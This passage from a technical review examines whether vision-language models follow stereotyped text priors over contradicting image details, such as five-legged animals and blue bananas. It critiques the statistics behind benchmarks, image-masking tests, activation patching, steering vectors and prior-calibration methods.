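*Seeing is not Enough* (2026) gives another example of this, without a stereotype. Its questions could refer to more than one object in a picture, but models almost always answered as if the reference were clear. Even when they had to list the visible candidates first, four of the five models gave a single answer in 49–85% of cases.

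Some evidence from larger models suggests that recognising the animal contributes to counting errors. Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything in the altered CounterCount images except the parts to be counted. Blurring can't add detail to those parts, but accuracy rose by an average of 4.3 points across the 16 models, and stereotyped answers fell by 4.8 points. The effect is small, perhaps because models can still recognise the animal from a sharp leg or wing. The researchers also found that models gave the counted parts less attention, meaning less weight relative to the rest of the input, when they answered with the usual number. A detail may therefore be present in the encoder's output but have little effect on the answer.

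### Asking the same question eight times

If a model sometimes gives the right answer to a question it usually gets wrong, it may have the visual information even when it answers wrongly. Ling, Li and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes*, using the contradicting images from CDH-Bench. They had three models answer each multiple-choice question eight times, with some randomness in the wording of their reasoning. With eight tries instead of one, the share of questions with at least one right answer rose by 15 to 22 points, and the share with only stereotyped answers fell by 14 to 18 points. They conclude that perception is not the bottleneck.

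But more tries help a model that can't see anything. If the probability of a right answer is *p*, then:

chance of at least one right answer in *k* tries = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Random guessing among four options is right 25% of the time on one try, but it produces at least one right answer in eight tries 90% of the time.

Guesses that favour the stereotype could fully account for both published results. Suppose a model ignores the picture on 30% of the questions, choosing the stereotyped option 55% of the time and each of the other three 15% of the time. On the remaining questions, it gives the same answer on every try. Going from one try to eight would raise its score by 17 points and lower the share of questions with only stereotyped answers by 16 points. A better test would be to check whether the model picks the right option more often than either of the two irrelevant wrong ones.

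Ling and colleagues also examined the 132 questions, out of 285, that Qwen3-VL 8B got wrong. It had given the stereotyped answer to 109 of them. When they asked the 132 questions again and told the model to describe the relevant detail before answering, it corrected 35 errors, 28 of them stereotyped. They regard those 28 as a conservative estimate of how often the model had seen correctly but followed its prior.

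This evidence is also weak. The new prompt corrected 35 of the 132 errors, and random choices among the four options would have corrected about 33. It corrected 7 of the 23 errors that weren't stereotyped (30%) and 28 of the 109 that were (26%), so it didn't especially help with errors caused by the prior. Because the researchers repeated only the questions the model had got wrong, we can't tell how many right answers the new prompt would have made wrong.

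The model's descriptions are no more reliable than its answers as evidence of what it saw. One picture shows a chair floating in mid-air. The model chose "on the floor" in about seven out of eight tries, and in one of these it described the chair's legs as resting on the rug. It may have encoded the chair wrongly, or it may have generated the detail to fit the stereotyped answer.

Vo and colleagues, by contrast, concluded from repeated tries that the errors are persistent. When o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 tried each VLMBias question five times, they were right 18% of the time on average and got 27% of the questions right at least once, which Vo and colleagues considered a modest rise.

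### Wrong answers after correct perception checks

Fang and colleagues used perception checks that cover the disputed detail itself. For the beach caption, where the women are playing soccer and the men are playing volleyball, the researchers asked whether the picture shows soccer, who is playing which sport, and whether a misleading alternative is true, such as the women playing volleyball.

When a model passed every check, it seldom completed the caption wrongly. The five models together passed every check in 1,655 cases, and I calculate from the published percentages that about 7% of those cases ended in a wrong answer.

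 In these experiments, then, a detail that the model could report when asked directly rarely lost to the text prior.

When four models kept the answers they had guessed from the words alone, they passed the check on the misleading alternative only 16–30% of the time, compared with 53–61% when the picture had corrected the guess. But failing the check doesn't prove that a model missed the detail. The right answer to this check is "no" and the right answer to the others is "yes", so a model that tends to answer "yes" would score lower on it. The text prior may also affect the model's answer.

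Fang and colleagues then examined the few cases where a model passed the checks but still got the caption wrong. They reworded the captions to weaken the prior without changing the facts, for example by replacing "holding up to her" with "holding in front of her". They made 100 such pairs for each model, keeping only those for which the model still passed the checks. The rewording could change a wrong answer into a different one, which fits the idea that the prior had outweighed a detail the model could report.

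The researchers selected the pairs to show that such cases can occur, not to estimate how common they are. Rewording a caption changes more than the strength of the prior, so they don't claim that the prior is the only cause. A useful control would reword captions just as much without changing the strength of the prior.

### Changing the numbers inside a model

A probe shows what information a model contains, but not whether the model uses it. To find that out, researchers change the internal numbers and see whether the answer changes. They have two main methods:

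- Activation patching: run the model on two inputs, copy some of the internal numbers from one run into the other, and continue. If the answer changes to match the first run, the copied numbers carried information that mattered.
- Ablation: switch off one part of the model, usually by setting its output to zero. If the answer changes, the model needed that part to give it.

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* applies both methods to attention heads, small components that gather information from different parts of the input. The five models studied have 208 to 1,024 heads each. The inputs were images of recoloured objects, such as the blue strawberry, with the questions about their visible and usual colours. For each model, the researchers analysed only the objects for which it answered both questions correctly. This left 73 to 212 of the 467 objects, depending on the model.

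The researchers copied each head's output between the two runs and found that 2.5–4.8% of the heads were unusually influential. They then switched off the "promoting" heads (1.6–3.8% of all heads), whose copied output had moved the answer towards that of the run it came from. This changed 68–96% of the answers about the usual colour, but only 0.8–7.5% of the answers about the visible colour. The paper concludes that these models answer from the image by default and need a few particular heads to answer from memory.

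How the researchers chose the heads may have influenced this result. They compared two questions about the same picture, so some of the heads may distinguish "here" from "usually" rather than hold any knowledge of strawberries. In a second experiment, they changed the picture but not the question, which selects heads that respond to the visible colour.

| Model | Heads chosen by changing the question: usual-colour / visible-colour answers changed | Heads chosen by changing the picture: usual-colour / visible-colour answers changed |
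|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 84.9% / 1.4% | 1.4% / 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 68.4% / 2.4% | 0.5% / 9.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 75.0% / 7.5% | 3.8% / 32.1% |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 95.9% / 0.8% | 35.7% / 17.4% |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 88.7% / 1.7% | 25.7% / 1.8% |

With the second set of heads, the pattern reversed in three of the five models, but no set of heads disrupted answers about the visible colour as thoroughly as the first set disrupted answers from memory. The original pattern also appeared with other kinds of unusual picture, such as a snowplough clearing sand, although each model had only 17 to 33 usable examples. In these tests, switching off the promoting heads changed 38–59% of the answers from memory and 4–14% of the answers from sight.

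These results may not explain counting failures. The models were asked for the usual colour, so answering from memory was correct. When a model is asked about a picture of a five-legged dog and says it has four legs, answering from memory is a mistake. The same heads may be responsible, or the model may have lost the information about the extra leg much earlier, at a stage these experiments didn't examine. Switching off the promoting heads while a model counts legs would help distinguish these explanations. If those heads supply the usual number, the model should make fewer stereotyped errors without them.

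### When a model answers from memory unasked

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite case, in which the question is about the picture but the model favours the object's usual colour. They tested ten models on 493 recoloured objects and compared how strongly each model favoured the visible colour and the usual one. LLaVA-OneVision favoured the usual colour for 22 objects, the fewest of any model, and the 8-billion-parameter version of InternVL2 did so for 212, the most.

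To look for a missing detail, the researchers measured how far a model's internal numbers for the recoloured picture (*x*) were from those for the ordinary picture (*y*):

distance = √[(*x*₁ − *y*₁)² + (*x*₂ − *y*₂)² + …]

In most models, the distance was about the same whether the model answered with the usual colour or the visible one. In InternVL2, for example, it averaged 45.8 for usual-colour answers and 44.0 for visible-colour answers. If the models had failed to encode the new colour, the distance should have been smaller when they answered with the usual colour. Linear probes could also identify the colour from early layers about equally well in both groups. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models encode the colour but fail to act on it.

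This is the best evidence here that the model registered a detail but the stereotype outweighed it, although the evidence has weaknesses. A large distance shows only that the model registered some difference between the pictures, which may not have been the colour blue. Some of the failures may also depend on the wording or scoring. LLaVA-NeXT favoured the usual colour for 28% of the objects, but it named the visible colour correctly at least 86% of the time in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*.

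The patching results are harder to interpret. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues copied internal numbers from the run with the ordinary picture into the run with the recoloured one. In the nine models they patched, this changed 60–84% of the answers from the visible colour to the usual one. Copying only the numbers at the image positions had nearly the same effect in most models, while copying only those at the text positions changed almost nothing. The answer therefore depends on information spread across the image. But the ordinary picture also showed the usual colour, so a model that answered "yellow" after receiving the numbers for a yellow banana may have been reading those numbers correctly, without relying on its prior.

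Copying only the numbers at the last position, where the model produces its answer, changed at most 1% of the answers, but the heads in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* had large effects at that position. The results are compatible because one study changed the picture and the other changed the question, and they copied numbers at different depths in the network. Information about the picture may still be spread across the image positions at a depth where the last position has little of it.

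Even if colour errors mostly come from details that the model saw but the stereotype outweighed, leg-counting errors may have a different cause. Recolouring a banana changes every part of the image that shows it, whereas a fifth leg occupies a small area beside four similar legs. The encoder has to represent those legs separately before the language model can count them, and none of the patching experiments tested whether the encoder does so.

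## What does the comparison show that hiding the image does not?

Contradicting images are slow to make. A faster way to test whether a model uses an image is to remove it, or obscure part of it, and see whether the answer changes. Researchers can do this with any benchmark they already have. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) blurred, masked or removed the images for 42,078 questions from twelve benchmarks. Its test with contradicting images used 197 pairs.

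Hiding the image shows whether a model can reach its answer without it, while an image that conflicts with the words shows which one the model follows. The table compares three imaginary models that all guess "yellow" for bananas and "white" for cars when they have no image.

| What the model receives | Always uses the picture | Uses it only when its text prior is weak | Never uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
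| A yellow banana | "Yellow" | "Yellow" | "Yellow" |
| The banana question, picture hidden | "Yellow" | "Yellow" | "Yellow" |
| A red car | "Red" | "Red" | "White" |
| The car question, picture hidden | "White" | "White" | "White" |
| A blue banana | "Blue" | "Yellow" | "Yellow" |

Hiding the yellow banana doesn't distinguish the three models, because they all answer "yellow" either way. Hiding the car identifies the model that never uses the picture. Only the blue banana separates the first two models, but a contrast test also needs neutral items like the car, because without them we would wrongly conclude that the second model never uses pictures. LXMERT resembled the second model in the 2022 colour test, where it relied on the picture more for neutral objects than for stereotyped ones.

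### Removing the whole image

Text-only tests are useful for finding weak benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On unseen questions, it beat every leading vision-language model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. Many of the questions must therefore contain clues to their answers. But the result can't show that the models given the X-rays ignored them, and Asadi and colleagues don't claim that models never use images.

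The share of accuracy that a model keeps without images also needs a baseline. VQA-RAD, one of the six benchmarks in the same paper, has only yes/no questions. A model that scored 80% by always using the image, and guessed at random without it, would keep 62.5% of its accuracy (50/80).

The way researchers remove the image also affects the results. GPT-5.1 scored higher on all three benchmarks in this comparison when Asadi and colleagues left the image out without comment than when they told the model that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Researchers who use a blank image don't have to say that anything is missing, but the model may describe the blank, as FLAVA did when it answered "black".

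Refusals can also distort the results of hiding the image. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) proposes measuring multi-modal gain, which is the score with images minus the score without them. On the benchmark introduced in that paper, GPT-4V scored 57.1% with images and had a gain of 43.6 points, while InternLM-XComposer2 scored 55.4% and had a gain of 28.1. Their scores without images were therefore 13.5% and 27.3%, compared with 24.6% for random choice. GPT-4V probably scored below chance because it often declined to answer, which is sensible when the image is missing. Most of its advantage in gain came from its lower score without images, not from better answers about the images.

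### Changing the set of questions

Another approach is to change the questions so that a model can't score well by guessing. *Yin and Yang* (2015) did this for yes/no questions about clipart scenes by adding a similar scene with the opposite answer. As *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering* (2016) points out, a model that gives the same guess for both scenes gets about half the questions right, but never both in a pair.

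Goyal and colleagues extended the idea to photographs and all kinds of questions in VQA v2. A text-only model trained on the original dataset scored 48% on the original questions and 41% on the balanced ones. The 2016 competition winner fell from 60% to 54%. VQA v2 closely resembles the stereotype-contrast test, but it has few pairs where the stereotype is strongest.

Even in VQA v2, the answers that were common in training were also common in the test. For VQA-CP, Agrawal and colleagues grouped questions by their opening words and their answer, then put each whole group in either the training set or the test set. For example, "white" was a common answer to colour questions in training, while "black" was the most common in the test. Always giving the most common training answer for each type of question scored 35% on the original VQA data and 8% on the rearranged version.

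This shows how much a model depends on habits from one particular training set. Researchers have to train the model themselves, so they can't run the test on a finished commercial chatbot. Anyone who knows that the common answers change between training and testing can also raise a model's score by building it to avoid the answers that were common in training, without improving how it uses the images. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) found that almost all published methods evaluated on VQA-CP were designed specifically to do well on its test set. The paper calls this an example of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

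MMStar, the benchmark from the 2024 paper on multi-modal gain, keeps only questions that seem to need the image. Its designers gave 22,401 existing questions to eight language models without the images and discarded those that more than two models answered correctly. Three experts then chose 1,500 of the remaining 11,607. On these 1,500 questions, none of the 22 language models tested scored above 26.4%, close to the 24.6% for random choice.

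A filter like this removes the question about the yellow banana and keeps the one about the red car. The second imaginary model in the table could therefore score very high on the filtered benchmark, even though it ignores the image whenever it has a strong expectation.

However, strict filtering can accidentally produce something like a set of contradicting images. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without images, which left 240 of the 1,042 questions in a microscopy benchmark. With images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% on the full set but only 15.4% on the remaining questions, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. On these questions, the words had led all three models to a wrong answer, and GPT-5.1 apparently often kept that answer when it had the image. But the filtered set has no matching images to compare against, so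 we can't tell how much of the drop comes from the misleading words and how much from images that are hard to read.

### Hiding only the part that matters

Removing a whole image can't show which part of it a model depends on. Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021), in *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, therefore compared removing a single object with removing the whole image. They tested LXMERT and four other models of its generation on 1,000 photographs with five captions each. They hid the words for an object, such as "girl", and measured how well each model predicted them with the full picture, without the regions showing the girl, and with no picture.

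Removing the object made the predictions worse, but much less than removing everything, partly because other regions overlapped the object and still showed some of it. When Frank and colleagues removed more overlapping regions, the effect grew. They also replaced the removed regions with average values so that the input would still resemble ordinary data. Even so, with no visual information the models predicted the words worse than a text-only model trained on the same captions. The drop after removal can therefore be larger than the picture's contribution, because a model trained with pictures may handle text poorly without them.

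Zhang applied the idea to six newer models in September 2026. Zhang used a program to extract the main noun from each question and an object detector to find it in the picture, then blurred that region. A model counted as insensitive to an item if its probabilities for the next word hardly changed. Across the 18 combinations of six models and three benchmarks, the share of such items ranged from 40% to 97%.

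How the image was obscured explains much of this. Qwen3-VL 8B was insensitive to blurring on 41.5% of 200 items when one region was blurred, but on only 6% when the whole image was. The model clearly used the images, and it could often rely on information outside the blurred region. Most of the highest shares of insensitive cases came from HallusionBench, which contains many charts and diagrams. Zhang acknowledges that blurring one region works poorly on these.

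The choice of questions matters as well. The models tended to be insensitive to the same items, with an average rank correlation of 0.40, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. Zhang attributes the insensitivity to the items and to how these models are trained. But some of the agreement could come from the blurring, because all six models received the same blurred pictures. If the detector marked the wrong region, every model could reasonably keep its answer.

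Zhang's evidence that the models themselves are at fault comes from linear probes. On 83 items with little change in the output, probes on the models' image encoders could tell blurred pictures from clean ones 72–79% of the time, while the models' top answer changed on only 2–11%. Zhang subtracts the second figure from the first and reports a gap of 66 to 71 points. But a probe that guessed at random would be right 50% of the time, so most of that gap would remain even if the encoders had not registered the blur. An encoder could also detect a blur that gives the model no reason to change its answer.

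A model can have a low sensitivity score and still follow an image that contradicts the words. Suppose the words favour "yellow" over "blue" by 20 to 1, and a clear picture of a yellow banana favours it by 50 to 1. Together they give odds of 1,000 to 1, so blurring the banana lowers the probability of "yellow" from 99.9% to 95.2%. On Zhang's measure that is a shift of about 0.044, just under the cutoff of 0.05, so the model counts as insensitive. If the same model is shown a blue banana that favours "blue" by 50 to 1, the odds become 50 to 20 in favour of "blue", and the model gives that answer with a probability of 71%.

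### When "no" is still the right answer

Much of the evidence from hiding images comes from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a particular object is in a photograph. For about half the questions, the object is absent, so the correct answer is "no" whether or not part of the picture is hidden.

In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), Lan, Walter and colleagues tested seven open models on POPE and two other benchmarks. They first deleted image tokens, the pieces of encoded picture that the language model receives. Deleting 75% of them lowered POPE accuracy by only about three points for two of the models. But the researchers point out that the encoder had already mixed information between tokens, so the remaining ones may have contained information from the deleted ones.

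Covering the picture itself had a larger effect. Averaged over the seven models, POPE accuracy fell from 96% to 87% when half the image was black, to 78% when three quarters was black, and to 51% with no image. Lan and colleagues consider the losses from partial covering small for such severe damage. But suppose a model relies entirely on the picture and answers "yes" only if it can still recognise the object. If *q* is the share of present objects that it can still recognise, then:

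accuracy = ½ + ½ × *q*

An accuracy of 78% requires a *q* of only 56%, which seems plausible because a black cover may leave part of the object in view. The small loss could therefore occur even if the model relied entirely on the picture. The POPE sample was also small, with 300 questions according to the supplement to *Seeing without Looking*.

The same reasoning applies to Zhang's experiment. The detector marked a region for more than 97% of the POPE questions, although about half of them should concern absent objects, so it must often have marked something else. Blurring an irrelevant object shouldn't change a correct "no", which could account for most of the 42% of POPE items on which the models were insensitive.

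Zhou and colleagues blurred the pictures in seven increasing steps. On a corrected version of POPE, about half the answers stayed the same at every step, and 93% of these were right, while accuracy on all the questions fell from 93% to 57%. In their view, models are getting credit for answers that don't change as detail is lost. We would also expect roughly these results from a model that answers "no" whenever it can't find the object.

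### Hiding an object and replacing it

Lan and colleagues avoided the problem in a second experiment by using only POPE questions about objects that were in the image. They blacked out either the object's exact shape or a rectangle around it. In a third version, they used an image generator to replace the object with something unrelated. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for the six models tested on all three versions.

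| Model | Original picture | Shape blacked out | Rectangle blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| InternVL3 8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |

Qwen3-VL 8B looks like the worst model when the object is hidden behind a black rectangle, because it still answers "yes" 84% of the time. But when the object is replaced, it has the second-lowest share of wrong answers. LLaVA-1.5 hardly improves when the picture contradicts it. A ranking based on hidden objects would therefore have been a poor guide to how the models handle a contradiction.

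The right answer is unclear when the object is hidden. A black patch in the shape of a baseball glove still suggests a glove, and a black rectangle on a player's hand may well cover one. Replacing the glove makes "no" the right answer if the edit worked and no other glove is in view. Even then, a "yes" may come from the rest of the picture rather than a text prior, because a baseball field also suggests gloves.

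Lan and colleagues also let the models answer "unknown". With heavy noise over the picture, Qwen3-VL 32B chose it for 81% of the questions and Gemma 3 for 78%, while none of the other five models exceeded 16%. Forcing a choice between "yes" and "no" may therefore be part of the reason models seemed unaffected by damaged images.

Zhou and colleagues report results from both methods for one model, Qwen2.5-VL 3B. On average over the twelve benchmarks, it kept the same answer through every level of blur for 32% of the questions, so blurring changed most of its answers at some point. On the VLMBias pairs, it counted correctly in 138 of the ordinary pictures but repeated the same number for 131 of their altered versions. The questions differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a model can depend on the image for many of its answers and still get almost every altered count wrong.

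### Is it sensible to distrust a blue banana?

The contrast method works only for properties with a strong stereotype, such as the colour of bananas, and not for the number on a bus or the height of a bar in a chart. For these, researchers can still change the image so that the right answer changes, as in VQA v2. This shows whether the model follows the image, but not whether it would do so when a strong prior favours a different answer.

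Another objection is that contradicting images are rare in use. If one image in a hundred were contradicting, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.4 points at the average CounterCount scores. Someone who cares only about average accuracy could reasonably ignore the gap, but a doctor looking for exceptions could not. Malik and Johansson used mostly natural images, and the rare anatomical variants in the 2025 medical test came from real patients, so contradicting images aren't always artificial.

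One objection is that relying on a prior can be rational. Suppose one banana photograph in 1,000 shows a blue banana, the rest show yellow ones, and a model mistakes one colour for the other 1% of the time. In 100,000 photographs, it will read 99 blue bananas and 999 yellow ones as blue. When a banana looks blue to this model, "yellow" is therefore the right answer 91% of the time. A benchmark in which half the bananas are blue would penalise the model for a policy that works well in the world.

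Agrawal and colleagues took a different view in their work on VQA-CP. They thought it reasonable to expect a model that answers for the right reasons to recognise black, even if white was the most common answer in training. The two views conflict only when the model reads images unreliably. If the model misread one banana in 100,000 instead of one in 100, a banana that looked blue would be blue 99% of the time, and the best answer would be "blue".

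Neutral items can help settle which case applies, because they show how often a model misreads a property when it has no strong expectation. Qwen3-VL 32B, for example, named the colours of plain shapes without error but often got the same colours wrong on recoloured animals. Those errors are hard to defend as sensible caution about poor colour vision, although colours may be harder to read on animals than on plain shapes.

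A model might also give the stereotyped answer because the picture looks edited. But a question about "this image" has the same answer whether or not the picture is genuine, and telling models to report only what was visible barely helped on VLMBias. When a picture looks edited, the most useful reply would say that the banana in it is blue, and that this is unusual and may be the result of editing. A one-word answer can't include both points, so a benchmark meant to distinguish caution from error also needs open questions.

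### Which test answers which question?

| Test | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No image | Can the model find the right answer from the words alone? | Whether it uses the image when it has one |
| Blank image | What does the model answer without visual information? | Its text prior, if it describes the blank or declines to answer |
| Relevant region hidden | Does the answer depend on that part of the picture? | Whether an unchanged answer came from the words, the rest of the picture or a badly placed mask |
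| Different common answers in training and test (VQA-CP) | Does the model depend on habits from its training questions? | How models behave if researchers can't retrain them |
| Similar photographs with different answers (VQA v2) | Does the answer change when it should? | What happens when the stereotype is very strong |
| Questions that text-only models fail (MMStar) | How well does the model do when the words give little help? | Whether it ignores the image when the words suggest an answer |
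| Neutral items | Can the model read this property when it has no strong expectation? | Whether a strong expectation would change its answer |
| Matching and contradicting images | Which source wins when a strong text prior and the picture disagree? | Why that source won, and how the model handles properties without a stereotype |

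## Can the gap be closed, and does closing it mean the model looks more?

Researchers have tried to reduce prior-following errors by changing the picture, the prompt, the model's internal values or its training. Many of these changes raise accuracy on images that contradict the usual answer. This doesn't prove the model relies more on the image, because it can also improve by learning to avoid the usual answer.

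### How a gap can close without more looking

In a hypothetical test, each of 100 dogs appears in two pictures, once with four legs and once with five. A model counts the legs correctly for 40 of the dogs. For the other 60, it ignores the pictures and always answers "four". It then learns from training that "four" is often wrong in tests like this, so for 30 of those 60 dogs it answers "five" to both pictures, still ignoring them. The table compares this result with that of training the model to count the legs of 30 more dogs.

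| | Before training | After learning to avoid "four" | After learning to count more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on four-legged pictures | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Right on five-legged pictures | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Contrast gap | 60 points | 0 points | 30 points |
| Right on both pictures of a dog | 40% | 40% | 70% |
| Right on new pictures of the dogs with three legs | 40% | 40% | 70% |

Training the model to avoid "four" closes the gap completely, although the model still uses the pictures of only 40 dogs. Accuracy on the four-legged pictures distinguishes this from training the model to look more. Accuracy on the five-legged pictures doesn't, and the contrast gap makes avoiding "four" look better. If a model's guesses were all the usual answer before training, changing them can't add more right answers on contradicting images than it removes on matching ones.

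An intervention can also weaken the text prior. In the blue banana example, the words give odds of 20 to 1 for "yellow" and the picture gives odds of 7 to 1 for "blue". If the intervention lowers the text odds to 2 to 1, the model answers "blue" for the same picture, at odds of 7 to 2. For an equally clear picture of a yellow banana, it still answers "yellow", at 14 to 1. The model's visual reliance has risen because its answers depend more on the image, but it is no better at reading images.

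### Changing the picture

Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from the altered images in VLMBias. They used a segmentation program to cut animals and logos out of their photographs, and code to remove or change the surroundings in the drawings. The five models' average accuracy rose by 21.09 points, from 17% to 38%, and the share of stereotyped answers fell from 76% to 35%.

Only about half of that fall in stereotyped answers turned into right answers, and the share of other wrong answers rose from 7% to 27%. For o4-mini, stereotyped answers fell by 45 points while accuracy rose by only 12. Vo and colleagues conclude that the background encourages the biased answers, which seems right. But a model that no longer recognises a car may stop expecting the usual logo without getting better at counting the logo's parts. The comparison covers only altered images, so we can't tell how well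 the models would count in ordinary images without backgrounds.

Sun and colleagues tried adding visual information to PriVE-Bench. In one test, they showed the ordinary and contradicting images together, without saying which was which. In others, they supplied a crop of the relevant region or a panel with the full image and an enlarged detail. The table gives the percentage-point change in accuracy compared with showing the contradicting image alone.

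| Model | Both images together | Crop or zoom panel, whichever did better |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (closed) | +7.8 | +4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (closed) | +0.7 | +11.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | +10.1 | −1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | +9.5 | −2.2 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | +4.4 | +0.5 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | +4.0 | −5.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −8.0 | −5.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +11.4 | −0.7 |

Both closed models benefited from the closer views, while five of the six open models did worse even with the better of the two views. Two closed models are too few to establish a general difference from open ones. A real tool might help less, because the researchers made these views around regions they already knew to be relevant. Even with that advantage, the zoom panel lowered average accuracy on counting by 3.1 points. Sun and colleagues tested the views only on contradicting images, so the effect of the views on matching images is unknown.

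Showing both images helped seven of the eight models overall, but seeing two different pictures also gave them a hint that something had changed. On questions about missing object parts, however, accuracy fell for every model except GPT-5, and InternVL3.5 8B dropped from 31% to 1%. Sun and colleagues suggest that the ordinary picture may have strengthened the expectation that the part was there.

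### Asking for more thought

Telling models to double-check their answers helped only marginally on VLMBias. Vo and colleagues also compared answers by how much reasoning the models had written. On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose with longer reasoning to a peak of about 40% and then declined. Stereotyped answers kept becoming less common after the peak, so the decline came from other mistakes.

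The models set the length of their own reasoning and may have written most about the hardest questions, so the decline doesn't prove that long reasoning causes errors. At the other extreme, o3 used no reasoning on 36% of the questions.

o4-mini's accuracy rose from 23.2% to 25.1% when it had tools for cropping, zooming and running code. It used them on only 30% of the questions, and its accuracy was higher when it spent longer using them. Models trained specifically to count, such as Molmo-72B and the much smaller Moondream-2B, averaged 36%. This suggests that weak counting, along with the text prior, lowers scores on VLMBias.

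### Do worked examples help?

Vo and colleagues added solved examples to the prompt, using altered images such as five-legged pumas, and found that they didn't help. Some reasoning models even responded with doubts about whether the examples were valid. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues reported large gains from a similar approach. They used up to 32 examples, balanced the answers as far as possible, and mixed ordinary and altered images. Their five tasks covered leg counts, animal colours, the shapes of traffic signs, the direction an object faces and its position relative to another object.

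With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL 235B gained 27.2 points on contradicting images and 2.9 on matching ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on contradicting images and lost 1.6 on matching ones. The paper's figures for each task instead average to gains of about 23 and 17 points on contradicting images, so the exact sizes are uncertain. But in every task, both models gained more on contradicting images than on matching ones.

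The counting results came closest to what we would expect from a model that avoids the usual answer. The 32-billion-parameter model gained 32.6 points on altered animals and lost 7.0 on ordinary ones. If it had only learned to avoid the usual number, it should have lost about as much as it gained, so most of the improvement must have another cause. The model may give its text prior less weight because a prompt full of odd animals makes the usual number a less reliable guess.

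The examples don't seem to have taught the models to count. Wang and colleagues also tested pictures of 8 to 16 plain shapes, which have no usual number. Examples didn't reliably help, and accuracy fell for some counts, including 10 and 15. The researchers conclude that examples help a model use an ability it already has.

Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They gave the models no examples and blocked the pieces of the encoded image that seemed to identify the animal. Leg-counting accuracy on ordinary and altered animals combined rose by 14 points for Qwen3-VL 32B and 18 for Gemma 4 31B. Blocking the same number of random pieces helped less.

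The two findings about worked examples may not conflict. Wang and colleagues attribute the earlier result to too few examples with too little variety in their answers. Vo and colleagues also tested commercial models, while Wang and colleagues tested open ones and found smaller, less selective gains in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL. The test images may also matter, because examples helped least when an altered animal had four or five legs, and 68 of the 91 altered animals in VLMBias have five. Giving the commercial models balanced examples would show which of these differences matters.

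### Steering the internal numbers

Golovanevsky and colleagues developed a method called Pixels Versus Priors, which pushes a model towards the picture or towards its memory while it answers. It has four steps:

1. Show the model a blue strawberry, ask "What color is this strawberry?", and record its internal numbers at the last position of the prompt.
2. Show the same picture, ask "What color are most strawberries?", and record the numbers at the same place.
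3. Subtract the second set from the first, and average the differences over many objects.
4. Add this average, called a steering vector, to the model's internal numbers at several neighbouring layers as it answers.

Adding the vector makes the model favour the colour in the picture, and subtracting it makes the model favour the usual colour. Steering towards the picture changed 90–94% of the targeted colour answers and 67–86% of the size answers. In LLaVA-NeXT, it raised attention to the image by up to 40%, compared with 13% from changing "most" to "this" in the question. The answers therefore seem to draw more on the picture.

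The success rates cover only questions the model first answered wrongly, so they don't show whether steering would spoil right answers. Golovanevsky and colleagues don't report how steering changed the models' accuracy on matching images, which was 82–87% for colour beforehand. That accuracy may change little for questions about "this strawberry", because the picture and the prior agree. The risk is greater for questions about most strawberries, which the models already answered from the picture too often. The vector doesn't determine whether a question should be answered from the picture or the prior, so someone has to choose the direction.

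### Subtracting the prior selectively

In July 2026, three of the researchers behind CDH-Bench published selective prior calibration, a method that corrects answers without changing the model. Chen, Hu and Luo (2026), in *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence*, first score every answer option with the image and again without it. The scores are logarithms of probabilities, shifted so that they average zero over the options. The method then calculates:

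corrected score = score with image − λ × score without image

Suppose the options for a two-headed dog are "one" and "two", and their scores are 0.2 and −0.2 with the image and 1 and −1 without it. If λ is 0.5, the corrected scores are −0.3 and 0.3, and the answer changes from "one" to "two". For an ordinary dog with scores of 1.5 and −1.5 with the image, the same correction gives 1 and −1, so the answer stays "one". If λ were 2, the ordinary dog's scores would become −0.5 and 0.5, and the correction would change a right answer to a wrong one.

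The method therefore chooses λ separately for each question, using features such as how decisively the scores favour one option. Chen and colleagues fitted this rule on 70 pairs of images. The method replaces the original answer only if the new one has a clear enough lead and the scores fit one of two preset patterns. The table shows the results on the other 230 pairs.

| Model and question format | Contradicting images, before and after | Matching images, before and after |
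|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B, multiple choice | 66.5% → 74.3% | 96.5% → 97.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B, yes/no | 59.1% → 81.3% | 94.8% → 93.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B, multiple choice | 56.5% → 63.5% | 91.7% → 91.3% |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B, yes/no | 53.5% → 77.4% | 92.2% → 87.4% |

The multiple-choice gains are smaller but more convincing, because a general push towards "no" is enough to raise the yes/no score on contradicting images. Chen and colleagues tested this by replacing each question's prior with the average prior from the 70 fitting pairs. With slightly looser settings than in the table, Qwen3-VL still gained 20.9 points on yes/no questions, compared with 23.9 for the full method. On multiple choice, it gained only 0.4 points, compared with 8.3. Most of the yes/no improvement therefore didn't depend on the model's prior for the particular subject.

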